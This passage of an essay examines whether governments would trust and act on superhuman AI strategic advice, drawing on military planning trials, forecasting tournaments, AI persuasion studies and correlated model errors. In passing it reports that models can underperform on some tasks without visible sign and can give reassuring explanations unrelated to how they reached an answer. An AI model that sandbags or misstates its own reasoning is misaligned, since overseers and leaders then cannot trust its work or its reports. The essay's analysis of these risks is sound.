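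Air Force trials show that AI can draft plans much faster than people can check them. In one trial, human staff wrote three attack plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports a later trial in which 97 per cent of the best AI system's plans were sound, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners'. The colonel in charge told Breaking Defense (2026) that this comparison needed plenty of caveats. An obvious one is that the human figure covers ordinary planners, while the AI figure covers only the best system.

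If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan, the three human plans take 31 minutes to write and check, and the ten AI plans take 50. The commander has more plans to choose from but waits longer for them, unless he trusts the machine enough to have fewer plans checked.

### The intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. The US intelligence agencies ran a much longer test of whether an institution would adopt better advice, in this case from people.

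In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in forecasting world events. Five research teams recruited volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as a certain leader losing office by a certain date. IARPA graded the forecasts by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

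The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that it beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year, when IARPA had asked for 20 per cent, and by 78 per cent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. The project gave its volunteers about an hour's training in probability, put many in teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. It grouped the top 2 per cent together and called them superforecasters.

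From 2010, the agencies also had their own classified prediction market, where analysts with security clearances could bet on events and the price of a bet served as an estimate of the event's probability. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) found that the market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project's best method beat the market by about 30 per cent, although its volunteers had no access to classified information.

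Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) reviewed the evidence behind this last figure, which people often quote as proof that amateurs beat intelligence analysts. They found that part of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts. When its ordinary volunteers traded in a market, as the analysts did, they did about as well as the analysts. This should have been good news for the agencies, because they could have copied the project's method of combining forecasts without replacing anyone.

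American intelligence agencies did not make the method a regular part of their work, and their classified prediction market closed in 2020. Britain opened a similar platform for its officials, Cosmic Bazaar, the same year. Samotin and Horowitz, who later worked on the West Point study, interviewed American officials with Jeffrey Friedman for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2023). They attributed the American failure to adopt the method to bureaucratic obstacles, not poor forecasts.

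Tetlock has pointed to status as one such obstacle. Keeping score lets a junior analyst show that he is better than a senior one, and the senior one usually decides whether to keep score. A tournament also needs questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, but a president may want to know what Iran's leaders are thinking or what he should do about it. And a market price comes without an argument, so an official who acts on it can't explain why.

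This case counts against the idea that governments act quickly when someone with authority has little to lose. The method was cheap and threatened no weapon or strategy, and the Director of National Intelligence could have required every major estimate to include a scored forecast. The idea fits the case only if damage to senior analysts' standing counts as a large loss, but almost any reform threatens somebody's standing.

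### Where AI forecasting stands

AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, the main public test. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the test uses questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so a model can't have learned them in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices.

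The best models have improved quickly at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one tested a year later. Superforecasters were then ahead of the best models by 0.017. A forecaster who is 88.5 per cent sure of each answer, and right that often, will average about 0.102, while one who is 90.6 per cent sure, and right that often, will average about 0.085.

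The institute expected the models to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably already had. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

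Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has compared newer models with that sample since. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result. But the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

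Professional forecasters also beat AI bots in older contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives results for four quarters up to mid-2025. The bots trailed in every quarter, by 8.9 to 20 points, and the gap was widest in the last. These results are all well over a year old, so the July result is better evidence about current models.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench's market questions, on which forecasters see the current market price before they answer. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than they would have by copying that price. None, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. Where a good market exists, an official can get most of the benefit of a forecaster's advice from the market price, without any AI.

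Most secret plans have no market price. An AI system could put probabilities on a thousand forecasting questions overnight and write out its reasoning, which the classified prediction market could not do, but senior analysts could still block its forecasts.

Strategic advice also requires more than accurate forecasts. A forecaster might correctly give North Vietnam a 5 per cent chance of surrendering within a year, but Johnson also needed to know how stopping the bombing would change that chance. He could continue the bombing or stop it, and would see the result of only the option he chose.

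### What the laboratory leaves out

No experiment on officers or officials has reproduced the political pressures on McNamara and Johnson. McNamara had publicly backed the bombing of North Vietnam before he read the JASON study, and Johnson had an election to consider. The cadets at West Point had no earlier decision to defend, put no lives at risk when they misidentified an aircraft, and received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks for taking part.

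The cadets judging wing shapes also didn't have to consider whether a rival agency would gain if the machine was right. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that the department with the most money will build the best AI, which in Washington probably means the Defense Department, and that the system may reflect its owner's assumptions. The State Department would then have reason to reject even sound advice from it.

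Lushenko expects that leaders who followed a machine into a failed war could be blamed for it and face anything from censure to removal from office. That risk would make a minister more averse to AI advice than any participant in these studies. But fear of blame could also push him towards following the advice, because it would be on record, and if he overruled it and lost he would have to explain that record to an inquiry.

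## The arguments over superhuman strategic advice

Fear of blame could push a minister to follow an AI's advice, and it plays a large part in the most detailed case for rapid uptake. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his predictions about superhuman AI, made that case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. His main example was the COVID-19 pandemic, which he said did more than $10 trillion of damage. He thought it would have been worth spending $100 billion a year to prevent it, which would break even if it removed a 1 per cent yearly risk of such a pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back news of the first cases to protect their careers. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control stopped others from testing while it developed its own test, which was faulty. Shulman argued that with honest AI advisers, the Wuhan officials could have reported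 the outbreak and cited the advice in their defence, and the White House would have known which objections to overrule.

A pandemic suits this argument better than a war. Governments had new case counts every day, and hardly anyone wanted the virus to spread. In a war the results are harder to judge, and the enemy tries to make the advice fail.

### An adviser of one's own

Shulman allows that leaders may distrust an AI they are offered. An official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, for example, has good reason to question an answer that suits OpenAI. But the leaders of a country like the United States or China could have an AI that their own allies or subordinates had built, or at least audited. They could change their own decisions without first convincing anyone else.

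This might have helped President Johnson, who stopped trusting McNamara's findings when he stopped trusting McNamara. But people who build an adviser for a leader they depend on have a reason to make it agreeable. Shulman describes an extreme case in which a ruling party uses AI to raise its members' scores on a loyalty index and ends up with leaders who believe its propaganda. A president's allies could unintentionally cause a milder version of this by correcting the system whenever it criticised his policy.

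Shulman's other suggestion is better because it relies on political opponents. Computer scientists on the left and the right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine its inner workings to find out what it represents as true rather than what people would like to hear. If both sides' models gave the same answer, even a voter who understood none of the details would have a reason to believe it. He compares this to scientists of many religions agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived.

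That would be a good check for political bias, though both parties would have to do it before a crisis. It is a weaker check on the system's own aims. Evidence from 2026 shows that a model can perform worse on some tasks without any visible sign, so auditors cannot rely on how helpful its answers look. A leader may also fall out with the system's maker, as Hegseth did with Anthropic, even when nobody has found fault with the advice.

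### A record that everyone can see

A visible record of accurate forecasts could do more for trust than any audit, and AI is building one on short-run questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest that professional forecasters had clearly won a year earlier. This time, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily have been chance. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he explains that he changed his mind within a year. By then AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public tournament. He works with a company that makes such agents, but anyone could check the leaderboard.

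Strategy produces far fewer questions of this kind. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) conclude from the past two decades that today's methods will solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. But they list as an open question what would make AI better than people at devising strategy. Grossman and Goldman point out that language models became good at writing computer code partly because they had so much code to learn from and the answers were easy to check. Good data about warfare is scarce. Shulman sees a similar difficulty in economics, where a model can learn from what happens to a million different workers next year but has only one 2008 financial crisis to learn from.

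Suppose a president's generals produce war plans that succeed 50 per cent of the time, and he thinks it equally likely that an AI's plans succeed 50 or 70 per cent of the time. After one of the AI's plans succeeds, he should put the chance that it is the better adviser at 58 per cent. After four successes in a row he should put it at 79 per cent, but few presidents fight that many wars. He could learn much more from a few hundred of the AI's short-run forecasts if skill at those carries over to war plans, but he has no quick way to check whether it does.

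Shulman also expects a public record to make ignoring good advice politically risky. If everyone knew what an honest AI had recommended, a leader who did something else and failed would look much worse to voters. He thinks that if even 5 per cent of voters acted on this, the effect on elections could be enormous.

This could work for vaccines or school closures, but in wartime governments keep strategic advice secret, often for good reason. A published estimate that an offensive has a 15 per cent chance of success would encourage the enemy to hold out. Voters would probably learn only years later what advice their leaders had ignored, as Americans did when newspapers printed the Pentagon Papers in 1971. A leader who expected unwelcome advice could also choose not to ask for it.

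### Cover from blame

The same record is supposed to protect leaders who follow the advice. In Shulman's example, a government that buys a vaccine before the trials are finished may have to explain why it wasted the money. A government that waits is less likely to be blamed for the people who die in the meantime. Officials therefore tend to be too cautious, and Shulman thinks being able to cite a trusted AI would correct this.

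The excuse should work best for junior officials, who answer to somebody able to accept it. A president answers to voters, and the families of dead soldiers might not be satisfied that a machine recommended giving up the territory the soldiers died for. Shulman offers no evidence that voters would accept this, and Lushenko expects that they wouldn't. Where the excuse does work, it protects a minister whether the advice is good or bad. He then has less reason to check the advice, so he would act on more of the AI's mistakes as well as more of its good advice.

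### An unlimited staff

Even a president who knows what he wants has too few trusted people to carry it out. Shulman argues that President Trump wanted a vaccine quickly but could not put a competent ally in every office that might delay it. AI would end this shortage of trusted labour. The system could flag a commission that had gone home for the weekend without deciding, and show the president which rule to cancel or which official to replace.

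The historical cases give this argument some support. The wartime research sections were small, and more staff would have produced more findings and followed up more of them.

A large AI staff could also make advice easier to accept by reducing what the decision-maker stood to lose. For Johnson, an AI system could have worked through thousands of versions of a withdrawal from Vietnam, with different timetables, guarantees and public explanations, and looked for one he could survive politically. Shulman expects AI advisers to tell politicians how each option would affect their chances of re-election, which most policy analysis leaves out. This is the best reason to think that superhuman advice would fare better than the advice of McNamara's analysts. But Johnson could also have used the same system to put off defeat until after the next election, and it would presumably have helped him do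 that well.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will replace the machinery of government. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They class language models with markets and bureaucracies as ways of reorganising relations among people, and they expect the results to be messy.

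A simple example supports them. Suppose an order takes ten days to draft and then needs approval from ten officials in turn, each taking three days, for a total of 40 days. If AI drafts the order in a minute, the process still takes 30 days. The president could let AI approve orders too, but he would have to take that power away from ten officials who would probably want to keep it. Some of those approvals also exist to stop a president from doing something illegal or foolish.

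### Rivals and persuasion

Leaders might accept this disruption if they feared that a rival was getting better advice. Hill and Blair warn that a commander who rejects plans he doesn't understand may lose to an enemy who accepts them. Pruet and colleagues describe how a small difference in skill could suddenly become a large one. Some moves look attractive for several steps before they go wrong. If a move goes wrong at the sixth step, a government that can plan six steps ahead can use it to trap a rival that can plan only five.

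The government that most needs the advice would have the most trouble recognising that it does. If its own experts can follow a plan for only five steps, and those steps look fine, an AI's warning about the sixth will seem wrong to them. They may believe the warning only after a defeat, or after watching a rival win a war with AI's help. Fear of losing has mixed effects, since it sped up Ukraine's reforms but may have kept Johnson in Vietnam.

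Alternatively, the AI might simply persuade the leader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with several kinds of human persuader, including world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. After a typical conversation of 14 minutes, AI had moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters had. In a separate test, AI raised the average amount people donated from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

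The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much text it could produce. It answered in under a second with messages of almost 300 words, while human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Presidents who insist on one-page briefings impose a similar limit on their advisers.

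The participants were also online volunteers, who did not command an army or have staff to argue the other side. When the researchers contacted people again, typically after ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect would last long enough for a leader to sign an order, but perhaps not long enough to sustain a policy unless the leader kept talking to the AI. Warnings may help leaders resist. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive, and one form of disclosure reduced the effect on all 60 British policy issues in the study.

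Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. So a more persuasive AI would get leaders to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. If leaders learned this, they might reasonably trust AI less when it argued well.

### Plans that no commander understands

Good advice is harder to trust when it looks absurd. Hill and Blair take their example from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant planned to reach Vicksburg by abandoning his supply lines and marching between two enemy armies. His subordinate William Sherman, an excellent general, expected a disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

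Hill and Blair expect AI to produce many such plans, and think the most creative ones will be the hardest to understand. When the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol, experts at first thought one of its best moves was a mistake. Asking the AI to explain itself may not help, because it could give a reassuring account that has little to do with how it reached its answer, much as parents tell children that Santa Claus brings their Christmas presents.

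Unlike Sherman, who knew Grant and had to obey him, a president can reject an AI's advice, and his voters expect him to know why he is sending soldiers into danger.

Hill and Blair's remedy is to consult several AIs that different teams have developed independently. If the AIs agree on a plan, it goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people look into why. This doesn't require anyone to understand how any of the AIs works. Artillery crews already do something similar, firing only when separate calculations of the aim agree.

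This depends on the AIs making different mistakes, and so far they often make the same ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always erred together, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he gives as typical for human forecasters. This is probably partly because all three companies train their models on much of the same public internet.

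To see how this affects Hill and Blair's remedy, suppose that three AIs each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that they answer as if they were one system in some share of cases, and that their errors are independent in the rest. That share equals the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that all three are wrong when they agree |
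|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% |
| 0.77 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the AIs' errors are independent, an answer they all agree on is almost certain to be right, but at Spiro's level of correlation it is hardly more reliable than the answer of a single AI, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss. By his measure those errors would correlate perfectly, although neither forecaster had a blind spot. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, similarly argues that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on what it is compared with, because many models get the same difficult questions wrong. Spiro's three models were also much worse forecasters than the best models of 2026.

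But better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

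Adding more AIs does not help either. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of the same model are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than a team of the best ten. A government choosing among war strategists would not have the scores that let the organisers identify the best bots.

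So agreement between today's AIs deserves much less confidence than agreement between gun crews. Disagreement is more useful, because if similar systems reach different answers from the same facts, something probably needs a closer look. Hill and Blair's comparison also leaves out that gunners can correct their aim by watching where the shell lands, whereas AIs comparing plans before a war can only correct one another.

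Their remedy could also reject the plans it is meant to rescue. Grant would never have marched on Vicksburg if he had needed several good generals to come up with the same idea independently. It would be better to show one AI's plan to the others and ask them to find a flaw, since checking an unusual plan is generally easier than inventing it.

### The best available gamble

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that even a perfect intelligence would lose some of its battles, because capable enemies avoid being predictable. He uses the example of the German invasion of France in 1940. It succeeded brilliantly, but if the Allies had recognised the plan sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the German army. The best adviser in the world could have told Germany that this plan was its best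 option, but the plan would still have been risky.

Suppose an attacker can take one of two roads, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, no matter how clever he is. In a real war, a clever attacker has more options, such as spying and deception, but a good defender will try to leave as little as possible to exploit.

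Weisiger adds that a new military AI could have blind spots that an enemy could find. A country using it could also win a war without achieving its aims. The United States failed to establish the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength. He therefore thinks that the first country to get such an AI would gain less than many people expect.

His argument also bears on how quickly governments would learn to trust a superhuman adviser. Suppose the adviser offers a plan with a 60 per cent chance of success when the generals' best plan has 40 per cent. The first plan a president accepts from it will still fail four times in ten, and after a failure he may never accept another.

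Accurate odds also do not settle what a war is for. Two ministers can agree that an offensive has a 15 per cent chance of recovering a province and will kill 40,000 people, and still disagree about whether to launch it, perhaps because one cares more about the people living under occupation there. Better advice could end the many arguments that are really about facts. It might also make the remaining disagreement more obvious, which politicians often prefer to avoid.

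### Slow organisations and sudden reliance

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When AI agents attempted open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

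Military leaders have reached similar conclusions. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact would depend mostly on how well forces absorbed it: "if your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." Grossman and Goldman add that in armed forces the people who manage the computers, build the models and run operations usually belong to separate units. A useful model can fail to pass from one unit to another.

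This view fits Coastal Command's wait for its shallow fuse. It fits Johnson less well, since he could restrict the bombing of North Vietnam in a single speech. Organisations slow down advice that thousands of people have to carry out, but when one person can act on it by giving an order, the delay depends on whether he wants to.

Such a person could also turn to AI too quickly. Vaintrob gives several reasons to fear adopting AI late, in a crisis. The best systems will be more powerful by then, and so more dangerous to use without testing. Fewer companies may control them, leaving officials less power to negotiate. Officials are also likely to drop burdensome safeguards when they need them most. She recommends having teams of outside experts ready to join the government at short notice, and keeping staff who could take over if a system failed.

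Several of the forces that Shulman hopes will get governments to act faster on good advice would make this worse. A frightened minister would have little time to check a recommendation, and the AI would probably argue well for it. If the recommendation turned out badly, he could say he had followed the best advice available. Governments can act quickly on unsound advice even without AI, as the US did on the proposal for McNamara's barrier in Vietnam.

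Practice would reduce this danger. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that officials have a "visceral belief gap" about AI more than a lack of information. Ministers who had used an AI adviser on fifty minor questions would have some sense of when it tends to be wrong, so they would be less likely to ignore it in a crisis or to obey it blindly.

### Two recommendations in one war

Imagine a country that has been at war for eighteen months with a neighbour that occupies one of its provinces. Its general staff has an AI adviser that is better than any human strategist. In the same week, the adviser recommends changing how the army moves its supplies and changing what the country is fighting for.

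The first recommendation is to send supply trucks to the front singly, at irregular times, instead of in groups of ten. Enemy drones destroy 6 per cent of the trucks on each trip, and the AI calculates that the change would cut the losses to 3 per cent. The AI has the access it needs, because it already receives the loss reports and the officer who runs the supply route reads its advice every morning. He doesn't believe this advice, since his drivers feel safer in groups, but he can test it. For two weeks he sends half of his trucks in groups and half singly. After 400 trips by each method, he has lost 24 trucks travelling in groups and 12 travelling alone. If the two methods were equally safe, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 25.

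He can make the decision himself, and he only has to give up a habit. The change requires a new timetable and perhaps two more weeks to reach the other supply routes, and takes about a month in all. The enemy will probably start hunting single trucks before long, and this will show up in the same loss reports.

The second recommendation is to stop trying to retake the province and seek a ceasefire along the present front line. The AI estimates that the army has a 15 per cent chance of recovering the province within two years, and that the attempt would kill 40,000 people. The evidence is harder to get than it was for the first recommendation, because it is scattered among the army, the intelligence service and the foreign ministry, and no file records what the enemy's leader would really accept. The report goes to the president through his national security adviser, who designed the present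 strategy.

Suppose the president reads it all the same. He can't test the estimate by trying a ceasefire on half the front for two weeks. His generals put the chance of success at 50 per cent. A second AI also estimates 15 per cent, but both systems rely on the army's own figures for enemy losses. If the army attacked and won, that would not prove the estimate wrong, because an attack with a 15 per cent chance of success works about one time in seven.

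Even if the president believes the forecast, he still has to decide whether to keep fighting. He has promised to recover the province, refugees from there vote for him, and a party in his coalition would leave the government if he agreed to a ceasefire. The AI might find that an ally's guarantee and compensation for the refugees would keep the coalition together, and he might accept a ceasefire if he could stay in office. He might also ask the AI for the least damaging way to keep fighting until the election. He would still have to judge whether a 15 per cent chance of freeing the province is worth 40,000 lives, which no forecast can settle.

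Carrying out the advice then depends on people he doesn't command. The enemy has to agree to the ceasefire, allies have to guarantee it, parliament has to approve it, and soldiers who have lost friends in the province have to hold their fire. The talks could take months. If the AI's estimate leaks meanwhile, the enemy will learn that the president's own adviser expects him to lose, and will have much less reason to settle for the present line.
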